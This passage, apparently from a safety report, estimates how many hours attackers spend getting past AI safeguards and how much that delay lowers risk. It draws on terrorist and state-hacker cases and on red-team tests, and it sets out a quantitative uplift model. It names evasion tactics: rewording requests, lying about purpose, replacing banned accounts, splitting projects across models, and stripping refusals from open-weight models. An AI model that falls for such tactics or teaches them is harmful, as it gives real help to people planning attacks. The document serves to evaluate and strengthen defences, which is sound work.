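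The groups put serious effort into the training. Foreign operatives visited the camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that the instructors came from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that they taught on laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. Each faction then set up a specialist unit to manage the accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed their questions to the unit or to a commander.

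Nobody recorded how many hours the training took. If the large session had lasted a 40-hour week, it would have taken 1,200 to 2,000 person-hours, roughly what participants put in attacking the final version of Anthropic's classifiers. But Boko Haram's trainees could apply what they learned to every later question, while the bounty participants were working on a single system. An organisation can put far more effort into evasion than a lone plotter can because it spreads that effort over many users and attacks.

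All of this is testimony, and some of it sounds like boasting. Modern Ghana quotes one former member as saying, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," but others described refusals. HSToday notes that some requests were for general information that also has harmless uses. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks or test whether the group's methods would work on the latest safeguards.

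According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, and 18 fighters died in training while eight made the jump. A group that accepts such losses is unlikely to give up when a chatbot refuses.

Boko Haram used AI for conventional purposes, though some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, thinks AI is more likely to improve what such groups already do than to give them new weapons. AISI's testers needed hours to get past some models' safeguards in biology but only minutes in other domains. Boko Haram's success in getting answers about explosives and tactics is therefore weak evidence that it could have got past the biological safeguards.

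### Lone attackers and a state-backed group

Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police. OpenAI said ChatGPT's responses contained publicly available information and warnings against harmful or illegal acts. Guy Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May, had researched explosives with an AI chat program, according to a federal complaint against his alleged supplier. That month, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, DW reports.

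These attackers may have met little resistance. Livelsberger got a warning along with his answers, and a model may have no reason to refuse help with a manifesto if the user hides what it is for.

The hackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had far more resources. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that the group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The operators lied to Claude about their identity and purpose, so they expected it to refuse an honest request. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts as it found them. Its account does not give the hours the operators spent deceiving the model.

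| Case | Did the model refuse? | How long the user kept trying | Response to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | It answered, with warnings | Not known | Not known |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | It helped with the manifesto | Not known | Not known |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Not known; OpenAI banned the account | Not known | Used a second account |
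| Boko Haram, from 2023 | Sometimes | Years, as an organisation | Reworded requests, asked trainers, changed accounts |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Operators expected it to | Not known | Lied about their identity and purpose |

The lone attackers became known because they attacked, and GTG-1002 because Anthropic's monitoring detected it. Like the older case histories, these cases leave out people who gave up and anyone who got past the safeguard unnoticed but then failed in the laboratory. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and they look better when their monitoring worked than when it didn't. No public case shows anyone spending weeks on jailbreaks to get help with a biological weapon. This may be because nobody has tried, or because a careful user did and the company never noticed.

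### Bans and the users who come back

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed eight people in the Canadian town, most of them at a secondary school, DW reports. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They found a breach of the rules but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not tell the police. It has since made its reporting criteria more flexible, and O'Leary writes that it would report the same account today.

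The ban did not stop the attacker from using ChatGPT under another account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who sign up again, but it missed this one. The company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary does not say in the letter when the attacker opened or used the account, or what they used it for, so it is unclear whether evading the ban helped the attack. But a teenager with no known technical training did evade it unnoticed, and the company lost track of someone it had already judged dangerous enough to ban.

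One case can't show how often banned users return, and O'Leary gives no overall figure. Some extremists expect bans and plan for them. *Technology evolves the tactics*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes users who discuss their own bans so that others learn where the limits are, and banned users who teach others how to carry on elsewhere. Some recommend tools with weaker moderation, and others ask someone else to do the tasks most likely to get an account flagged. A community can therefore learn from a ban what to avoid, even if the banned user never returns.

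How much a ban delays someone depends on how many answers he gets from each account and how long it takes to open a new one. If a plotter needs 200 answers and gets 20 from each account before the company bans it, he will need nine replacements. Opening them at two hours each would take 18 hours, or about 3% of the 520 hours available to the part-time plotter imagined earlier. If identity checks raise the time to 20 hours each, opening them would take 180 hours, or 35%. These figures are invented, but they show that a ban alone adds little effort if signing up again is easy.

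Klempner proposes giving the most advanced capabilities only to users who have verified their identity to some degree. He argues that people behave differently when they believe someone knows who they are, so a check may deter attackers even if they could evade it. The Tumbler Ridge case somewhat supports his proposal. OpenAI found the second account once it had a name, so comparing names at sign-up might have exposed the account earlier if the attacker had given a real name.

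Identity checks would probably be less effective against an organisation. Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria helped Boko Haram's units manage their accounts and subscriptions, according to HSToday, and a contact with a clean record could pass a check on the group's behalf. The extremists who ask others to do their risky tasks could use the same method. But each helper is another person who might be caught or talk to the police, and a lone actor may have nobody to ask.

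### How fast developers patch

Developers patch jailbreaks that circulate publicly. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the techniques they tested instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have already blocked the exact prompts. They found that the idea behind a prompt often still works after the prompt itself is blocked. A novice who copies an old jailbreak word for word may therefore fail, but someone who understands why it worked can write a new version.

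A developer can also fix the safeguards in one domain and leave others open. The expert on Timm's team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A plotter who switched from biological to chemical weapons because of the fix would have found the model no better defended than before.

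There is little public evidence on how quickly developers patch safeguards. Anthropic took ten days to investigate GTG-1002, but it was tracing accounts, not repairing a safeguard. The nineteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 may reflect the government's decisions as much as the engineering. Both periods are shorter than the month that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer, and far shorter than the plots that lasted years. But Boko Haram's trainers had strong reason to keep secret any methods that worked, and developers would then not know what to patch.

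### What novices manage in trials

Trials with novices avoid some of these problems, because researchers can watch people who fail as well as those who succeed. In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which people without biological training worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses.

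That percentage suggests that a refusal won't send most novices away. It doesn't show that nine in ten novices could find a universal jailbreak, because the participants were answering set questions, many of which a legitimate student might ask, and some may have met no refusals at all. The figure also comes from their own impressions, not a count of the hours they spent getting past refusals. The same model could take an expert seven hours to jailbreak for openly harmful requests and still readily help a novice with a coursework-like problem.

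Getting an answer is also only part of the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published the same month, Hong and colleagues report a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled parts of the work needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The researchers found no significant difference on any single task either, although the AI group did somewhat better on most.

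Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the laboratory work, not how long they would persist against a safeguard. The result still bears on how much effort a safeguard must withstand. If a model barely improves a novice's chances in the laboratory, the hours he spends jailbreaking it are mostly wasted, and his getting past the safeguard does little harm to the public. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and more capable ones may help more.

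Klempner gives more detail on the conversations Alice's testers had with leading models. In one 54-page session, a model helped with every stage from obtaining dangerous biological material to using it. In another, a model refused a request about an explosive device, then answered it after the tester added one word. Specialists with doctorates judged whether the answers were accurate and usable.

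A one-word change takes seconds, so a refusal that can be bypassed that way uses up almost none of the effort an attacker is willing to make. Klempner blames the design of services that let a user carry on in the same conversation after a refusal. Some developers, including Anthropic, can close the conversation instead. The user can start a new one, but he loses the context he had built up over many pages, and a developer that links his conversations can see him try again.

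### Why break the strongest model?

A plotter refused by a well-defended model can try another. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around", since some leading models are much harder to break than others. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards, according to an article carried by fast-feed. On this view, the effort an attacker needs depends on the weakest model that is good enough for his purpose, and hardening the best-defended model further does not increase that effort.

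A counter-terrorism group's tests in July 2026 support this view. The group put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, without jailbreaks or second attempts. The models fully refused only 57% of the time, according to coverage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

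If models refused independently at those rates, a user who asked three of them about explosives would have about a 50% chance of being refused by all three. For a question about chemical weapons, the chance would be about 4%. Real models' refusals aren't independent, because their developers tend to worry about the same questions. The averages also come mostly from open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about the best-defended ones. But a user who tries several models will choose the ones other people recommend rather than pick at random.

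Open-weight models make this easier still. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% for less than $200, which is under 1% of the budget Clymer and colleagues give their novice. People also share models whose safeguards have already been removed, and two of these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests in the July tests. Nobody can ban the users of such models, because no company sees their requests.

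Klempner gives two reasons why safeguards on the leading closed models still matter. Open models are less capable, especially at the hardest technical tasks, and switching to one takes effort. He claims that learning to use and jailbreak an open model is enough to double the effort of an attack. That estimate seems far too high. It would mean another 520 hours for the part-time plotter, even though he can download a model that somebody else has already stripped of its safeguards. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but a user can rent access to them.

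The difference in capability between open-weight and closed models is the better argument. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer was about to release as an open-weight model, with leading closed models on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5. The test did not cover biology, but it suggests that an attacker who switched to an open-weight model would get much less help on a long task. Removing a large model's refusals can also make it less capable.

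Attackers with a choice have sometimes preferred the protected models. GTG-1002 could have run an open-weight model unobserved on its own computers, yet it took the trouble to deceive Claude. Juelich writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for a rocket. Both examples fit Klempner's claim that the strongest models offer help that others can't. They also suggest that these users did not find the safeguards burdensome enough to drive them away.

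How much switching models weakens a safeguard therefore depends on the weapon. For an ordinary attack, a plotter may not need an open model. Juelich reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced workable attack plans for investigators from the US Government Accountability Office. Someone like Endo, who needed to know why his cultures kept failing, would have had more reason to want the best model, and a refusal would have hindered him more. Yet he worked on the problem for five years, with interruptions. If open models match today's best closed ones within five years, a plotter as patient as Endo can get past the safeguard by waiting.

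## Models that turn hours of jailbreaking into risk

A developer can measure how many hours its safeguards delay an attacker, and researchers can estimate how long attackers will keep trying, but neither figure alone gives the risk. Clymer and colleagues combine the two in an "uplift model", the core of their 2025 safety case. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this model as the link between red-team results and an overall risk estimate. The model estimates the yearly harm that an AI assistant adds, for example in expected deaths. The developer releases the assistant only if that figure is below a limit the developer set in advance.

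### The inputs

The model compares three situations, in which attackers have no AI assistant, an unguarded one that answers every request, or the guarded one the developer wants to release. For each situation, a success curve gives an attacker's chance of success for any amount of time he spends.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | Time an attacker invests in one attempt | Variable |
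| *f*(*t*) | Probability density of *t*: how common each level of patience is among attackers | Experts on the threat |
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| *p*_none(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
| *p*_pre(*t*) | The same with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
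| *p*_post(*t*) | The same with the guarded assistant | Calculated |
| *r* | Number of requests answered so far | Variable |
| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per unit of time to the unguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered | Red team |

Only *E*(*r*) comes from attacking the safeguards. Each red teamer works through a list of harmful requests, and a grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). This gives one curve per red teamer. The developer merges the curves and extends them beyond the hours anyone worked. *E*(*r*) is a random variable because attackers differ in skill and luck.

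### From evasion time to risk

The risk without an assistant, the risk with the guarded assistant and the uplift *U* are:

*R*_none = *aD* ∫ *p*_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*_post = *aD* ∫ *p*_post(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*U* = *R*_post − *R*_none

Each integral runs from zero to infinity. It multiplies the chance of success at each level of patience by how common that level is, then adds up the results to give the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

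One circulating version of the paper uses *p*_pre in the formula for *R*_none, which must be a mistake. With that term, the uplift would never be positive, however weak the safeguards were, because a guarded assistant can't help an attacker more than an unguarded one.

Nobody can observe *p*_post directly before release, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from *p*_pre:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

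With the unguarded assistant, an attacker who has made *r* requests has worked for *r*/*Q* hours. With the guarded one, he needs *E*(*r*) more hours to get the same *r* answers and reach the same point in his project. Suppose he makes one request every four hours and has spent 30 hours on evasion by the time he has 40 answers. His chance of success after 190 hours is then what it would otherwise have been after 160. In this model, a safeguard only delays the attacker, without making any step of the project harder, so it prevents an attack only if he runs out of time.

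### One attacker's 520 hours

All the times in these equations must be in the same unit, so a developer has to assume how many hours a week the plotter works. The part-time plotter from earlier sections works 20 hours a week for 26 weeks, or 520 hours. Over the same period, five hours a week would total 130 hours, and 40 would total 1,040. A seven-hour jailbreak takes more than 5% of the smallest total and less than 1% of the largest. Case files rarely record weekly hours, so this assumption can affect the result as much as the measured jailbreak time does.

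All the figures in this example are invented. With a model without safeguards, the plotter's project would take 400 hours and 100 requests, leaving him 120 hours to spare. The table shows what happens when he also has to find jailbreaks.

| Hours to find a jailbreak | Requests before a patch stops it | Jailbreaks needed | Evasion cost in hours | Whole project in hours | Done within 520 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
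| 7 | No patch | 1 | 7 | 407 | Yes |
| 7 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 435 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 34 | 238 | 638 | No |
| 70 | No patch | 1 | 70 | 470 | Yes |
| 70 | 20 | 5 | 350 | 750 | No |

A seven-hour jailbreak that keeps working adds less than 2% to the time the project takes. Patching it after every 20 requests raises the total jailbreaking time to 35 hours, which still leaves the plotter ample time to finish. A novice who needs ten times as long to find a jailbreak can also finish if the first one keeps working. But if his jailbreaks are patched too, the two effects multiply and he fails. When his 520 hours run out, he has 60 of the 100 answers he needs and has just found his fourth jailbreak.

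The three-request row follows the test that Clymer and colleagues propose. Their hypothetical developer patches once a day in deployment, and experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. At that rate even the fast attacker fails, but only if the developer detects every jailbreak. If the developer misses one that keeps working, the first row applies. An attacker who needs seven hours to find a jailbreak can therefore spend 7 hours or 238 in total, depending on how well the developer detects jailbreaks.

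The table also assumes that every new jailbreak takes as long to find as the first. If the novice's four later jailbreaks took at most 12.5 hours each, perhaps because he only had to change the old one slightly, he would finish in time. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure this even when jailbreaks are rare. Whenever a red teamer finds one, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each to a different red teamer, so that a single find produces several observations of how well patching works.

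Patches arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on how much an attacker works, so his weekly hours matter even if his total stays the same. Suppose weekly patches force him to spend seven hours a week finding a new jailbreak. If he works 20 hours a week, he has 13 left for the project and needs 31 weeks, but he is willing to spend only 26. If he worked the same 520 hours over 13 weeks, at 40 hours a week, he would have 33 hours a week for the project and would finish in the last week.

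The model adds the time spent evading safeguards to project time, so it overstates the delay for projects that involve a lot of waiting. A plotter who waits two months for equipment, as Aum once refused to do, can look for jailbreaks in the meantime. Evasion still takes him hours of work, but it doesn't delay the attack.

### How much evasion cost is enough

Let *B* be the hours an attacker is willing to spend, *M* the hours his project takes with an unguarded model, and *N* the hours it takes without any model. If evading the safeguards takes *E* hours, the project takes *M* + *E* hours with a guarded model. He runs out of time if *E* exceeds his spare time, *B* − *M*. He would finish sooner without the model if *E* exceeds the time the model saves, *N* − *M*. The model doesn't help him in either case, so *E* has to exceed only the smaller of *B* − *M* and *N* − *M*.

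In the example, spare time is 120 hours. If the plotter could do the project without AI in 460 hours, the model would save him only 60. A safeguard that took him more than 60 hours to evade would make the model useless to him, though he could still carry out the attack without it within his 520 hours. If he needed 1,000 hours without AI, the model would save him 600, and a safeguard that took just over 120 hours to evade would stop him. Someone who could never succeed without the model saves an unlimited amount of time by using it, so only his spare time determines how long evasion must take to stop him.

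When a developer doesn't know how patient attackers are, the target depends on whether an ordinary novice could eventually succeed without the AI model. If so, safeguards are enough against every attacker, including the most patient, when evading them takes longer than the time the AI saves. Clymer and colleagues give this as a case that experts could judge without a quantitative model. If novices can't succeed without the AI at all, no fixed number of hours is enough against everyone, because someone may always be willing to spend more.

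Spare time is also hard to estimate because it is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If the project took 300 hours with the model instead of 400, the plotter would have 220 hours to spare, and if it took 500, he would have 20. Errors of 25% in either direction therefore give an elevenfold range for the required evasion time.

### From one attacker to many

The risk integral repeats this comparison for attackers at every level of patience. The next table simplifies the integral to three groups, again with invented figures.

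| Hours invested | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 520 | 30% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 1% | 20% | 12% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.1% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

With ten attempts a year, the assistant would add 0.34 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.14 with them, so the safeguards remove about 60% of the uplift. The patient tenth of attackers account for almost four-fifths of the remaining uplift, compared with a little over half without safeguards. Safeguards that work by delay stop impatient attackers first, so the remaining risk depends increasingly on the long tail of *f*(*t*), which the planning-time datasets describe worst.

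The calculation also needs the full distribution of *E*(*r*), because some attackers may need far less time than the average. Suppose half of all attackers find a lasting jailbreak in 10 hours and the other half need 400. Among attackers with 120 spare hours, like the plotter, half would succeed, even though the average time needed is 205 hours.

### Two weeks, one month and three months

Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume that nobody can cause large-scale harm through the route in question faster than that. At 20 hours a week, two weeks is 40 hours, and a seven-hour jailbreak would take up more than a sixth of that. The share shrinks as attempts get longer, so the safeguard has its largest effect on the shortest ones.

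The developer also commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within one month of seeing that the risk is on track to reach the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden failure of all safeguards. Attackers start on random dates, and on a chosen day someone releases a universal jailbreak that the developer can't block. Every attacker then keeps the progress he has made and advances as fast as he would with the unguarded assistant. With the example settings, the risk averaged over many runs crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, and later levels off.

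The delay exists because attackers need months to turn answers into a weapon. It gives the developer time to improve the safeguards or, as a last resort, to restrict access to the assistant. But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the one-month response starts only when the developer recognises the danger. If the developer needs the whole month to respond, it must recognise the danger within two months of the jailbreak appearing. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to keep searching social media and black markets after release so that jailbreaks are noticed sooner.

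The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak's release doesn't change how many people start an attempt, or when. News of a working jailbreak could encourage people who had been holding back. They would need time to finish, so this would probably raise the eventual level of risk more than the risk in the first three months. The one-month and three-month figures are both illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the response period arbitrary, and the delay depends on the settings they chose.

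None of this works for harms that need only a few answers. Suppose an attacker needs three answers and a few days of other work. He can get all three in one sitting and finish the attack before the developer responds, so the three-month delay shrinks to days. The two-week minimum would even exclude him from the calculation. Nearly all the protection would have to come from the time he needs to get his first few answers, which for some models is only minutes. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question.

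### Shared jailbreaks and rearranged projects

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that attempts are independent. The formula for expected damage doesn't strictly need this, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are linked. If each of ten attempts has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 either way. But if all ten depend on the same jailbreak, there may be a 1% chance of ten successes at once, whereas with independent attempts the chance of even two is only about 0.4%. A limit on average annual harm doesn't distinguish between these situations, although ten simultaneous attacks could overwhelm a country's emergency services.

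Sharing also reduces the time each attacker spends evading safeguards. The novice who needs 350 hours under patching fails, and so would nine others like him working separately. If the ten shared the work of finding the five jailbreaks, each would spend about 35 hours and all could finish in time. A red team that searches for public jailbreaks will notice open sharing, but probably not sharing within a closed group.

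The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant. In practice they can rearrange their projects to get around the safeguard. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes attackers who give a strong, guarded model only the tasks that look innocent. They can take openly harmful questions to a weaker model without safeguards, which will answer them but can't manage the hard ones alone. If 80 of the novice's 100 requests looked harmless and needed no jailbreak, he would need only one jailbreak for the other 20. The time he spent on jailbreaking would fall from 350 hours to 70, which is few enough for him to succeed.

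The proposed red-team test covers part of this problem. Red teamers may reword a request, split it into pieces and use other AI models, so a thorough team would find the same shortcuts. They may also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker often needs a particular answer before he can continue. But the test depends on a fixed list of harmful requests, which no longer describes what an attacker needs if he designs his project around what the model answers freely.

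Other simplifications make attackers look more successful than they would be. In the test, red teamers can submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score, whereas an attacker may discover an error only after it has ruined weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues considered a more realistic version that penalises every wrong submission, but it works only if the red teamers don't already know the answers. The model also leaves out the chance that someone notices the attacker. At 20 hours a week, the novice's 350 hours of evasion would prolong his plot by about four months. With the illustrative 5% monthly chance of discovery used earlier, the police would have roughly a one-in-five chance of stopping him during those extra months.

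### Guessed curves and short tests

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The largest gap is in the success curves, *p*_none and *p*_pre. To draw them from data, researchers would have to give people different amounts of time, with and without a model, and record how many succeed. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for more studies of this general kind, which measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They object that current evaluations rely too heavily on static benchmarks and red teaming. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks, provides roughly one point on each curve, and only for part of the work.

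Without such data, the experts' guesses can determine the result. If they think a novice with an unguarded AI model has a 1% chance of success after 520 hours and the true figure is 10%, the risk model will understate that group's risk tenfold, however carefully the red team measured *E*(*r*). The risk model is more reliable for comparisons. A developer deciding whether to spend money on faster patching or stricter identity checks can compare how much each reduces the estimated risk, and an error in *a* or *D* affects both equally.

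Extending *E*(*r*) from hours to months is also risky. Suppose a red teamer gets ten requests answered in ten hours. A straight line predicts 100 answers after 100 hours, which is just within the time the plotter has. If the last success came from a universal jailbreak, the other 90 answers would take almost no extra time. If the red teamer picked the ten easiest requests, the rest might take many hundreds of hours. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the first ten hours without also looking at how the red teamer succeeded.

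A tester who stops early can also mistake a slow success for a failure. The automated attack in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) kept revising its prompts until they worked, and it eventually broke all 40 models. On 31 of them the median success took fewer than ten rounds, but the slowest success on any model took 926. A tester who stopped at ten rounds would have recorded the hardest cases as secure. Size didn't explain the differences, since among eleven models of similar size the average ranged from 1.6 rounds to 55. The models named in the results are fairly small open-weight ones, so these counts are a poor guide to the effort needed to break a leading company's layered safeguards, though stopping early is a danger when testing either.

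Clymer and colleagues recommend that red teamers work continuously after release, some of them for months, so that the developer has less to extrapolate. They also want the developer to drop contractors who perform much worse than the others, because bored red teamers stop looking for new attacks. However, this could remove someone whose slow approach would have succeeded after several months.

### Universal jailbreaks or one topic at a time

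Most of the tests described so far look for universal jailbreaks because, as Davies argues, serious harm takes many interactions with a model. Critics object that this is the wrong test for an attacker who finds his own jailbreaks, because he needs answers only on his own topic and can find a new jailbreak for each question.

The uplift model can represent both views as different shapes of *E*(*r*). The effort rises steeply and then stays flat if one universal jailbreak works for every question, but rises steadily if each question needs its own jailbreak. If each question took one hour, the plotter would finish his 100 questions with 20 hours to spare. He could succeed even if a bounty had run for thousands of hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. To stop him, the safeguard would have to make each question take more than 72 minutes, or more than 12 hours if he needed the model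 for only ten questions.

Jailbreaks that cover a single topic lie between these extremes. If the project had five topics with 20 questions each, and a jailbreak for one topic took seven hours, the plotter would spend 35 hours, the same as if the developer had patched a universal jailbreak four times. Timm and colleagues partly allow for this. They require a jailbreak to work in only one of their five domains, and most of those they found by random search worked in just one. But two jailbreaks that each worked on 60% of a domain's requests would both miss their 75% threshold, although a plotter who tried both would get answers to 84% if their successes were independent.

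Defenders of the universal test reply that question-by-question jailbreaking is conspicuous. Suppose the plotter triggers five blocked requests for every answer and the company bans an account after 20 blocks. He would trigger 500 blocks and need 24 replacement accounts. At two hours each, these would add 48 hours to the 100 he spends on jailbreaking, and he would run out of time. This reply depends on how strong the company's bans and identity checks are. If each new account took him 30 minutes, the replacements would add only 12 hours and he would still finish.

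A second reply is that someone who tricks a model into answering one question, for example by presenting it as fiction, may get an answer that sounds right but is wrong. That is a real obstacle for a novice, but universal jailbreaks can have the same problem. Testers could find out how much this matters by having specialists grade answers from both kinds of jailbreak.

The better test depends on where the attacker gets his jailbreaks. The universal test suits a novice who copies other people's methods, because a single published jailbreak would let him evade the safeguards with almost no effort. For a plotter who works alone on one topic, a developer needs the curve that Clymer and colleagues propose, which counts every useful answer however the red teamer obtained it. Bounty programs could supply such curves if they paid for each answer and recorded the time it took.

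## Standards that state an attacker's budget

A developer that knows how long its safeguards delay an attacker still has to decide whether that delay is long enough. Makers of safes and security hardware have faced the same decision for decades, and their standards specify who attacks, with what tools and for how long. The rules for AI models mostly let the developer decide all three.

### The work factor

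Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, borrowed the idea of a "work factor" from analysts of physical security. A designer compares the effort needed to get around a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, with 26⁴ (456,976) possibilities. Someone typing one every five seconds would need up to 26 days without a break, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second. The work factor therefore means little until the designer specifies the attacker.

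Saltzer and Schroeder thought the idea suited computers imperfectly. An attacker can try every password, but against many other protections he can only search for a mistake in the design or wait for a fault, and they thought it very difficult to estimate how long that would take. Looking for a jailbreak is a search of this kind. FAR.AI's random draws from a fixed collection of techniques are closer to guessing passwords, which is why Timm and colleagues could calculate a minimum cost. A calculation from a fixed collection could not have predicted how long AISI's experts would need to develop their own attack on GPT-5.5.

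The two computer scientists also discussed "compromise recording", in which a reliable record of a break-in partly replaces prevention. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can easily get into, but not without leaving visible damage. They said computer systems rarely relied on such records because a clever intruder could alter them. A company that runs an AI model on its own machines is better placed to use them, since users can't normally reach its logs. But it still has to recognise a dangerous conversation, and OpenAI's reviewers found no imminent plan in the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

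### Minutes, tools and traces

A safe's rating specifies how long the safe must resist attack, which tools the attacker may use, and what counts as failure. The table shows three gun-safe levels from UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, three of the classes in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), and the US Navy's figures for one type of government security cabinet.

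| Product | Attack | Time it must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Gun safe, level one | One technician with common hand tools | 5 minutes |
| Gun safe, level two | Two technicians with carbide drills and pressure devices | 10 minutes |
| Gun safe, level three | The most advanced tools; a smaller hole counts as failure | 10 minutes |
| TL-15 | Tools, against the door and front | 15 minutes |
| TL-30 | More tools, including power saws, against the door and front | 30 minutes |
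| TRTL-60X6 | Torches and tools, against the door and body | 60 minutes |
| Government cabinet | Forced entry | 10 man-minutes |
| Government cabinet | Covert entry, with traces that only an inspection would reveal | 30 man-minutes |
| Government cabinet | Surreptitious entry, without a trace | 20 man-hours |

The second and third gun-safe levels both last ten minutes, so time alone doesn't distinguish them. The cabinet takes 120 times as long to open without leaving a trace as it does by force. Jailbreak tests also differ in whether the attacker must avoid detection. A test that lets a red teamer continue after hundreds of refusals is closer to opening the cabinet by force, while OpenAI's bounty, which disqualifies attacks that trigger moderation, is closer to opening it without a trace. If a developer published how long the same model withstands each kind of attack, outsiders could see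 how much time its monitoring adds.

The clock in a safe test runs only while a tool is touching the safe. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, points out that a real burglary therefore takes far longer than the rating. Red-team hours likewise count only active work, while the length of a plot includes the time between periods of work. The retailer adds that testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand. A rating therefore measures resistance to a well-informed attacker, and an ordinary burglar will usually need longer.

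Wagner explains in *Principles for Building Secure Systems* that the owner of a TL-30 safe needs guards who can respond within 30 minutes, because the safe is only expected to resist a burglar for that long. For an AI model, account reviews and patches do the job of the guards. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, the developer has to notice and stop the attempt within those seven hours to keep the attacker from getting a first answer. A burglar can empty a safe in one visit, but a plotter with a long project has to keep returning to the model, so the developer may still have time to stop him after the first answer.

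### Scoring a jailbreak under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Their manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), says that the most demanding tests need only consider attackers with up to a "High" attack potential. A product fails if an attacker at or below that level could exploit any weakness the evaluators find. Evaluators report weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, but they don't have to look for them.

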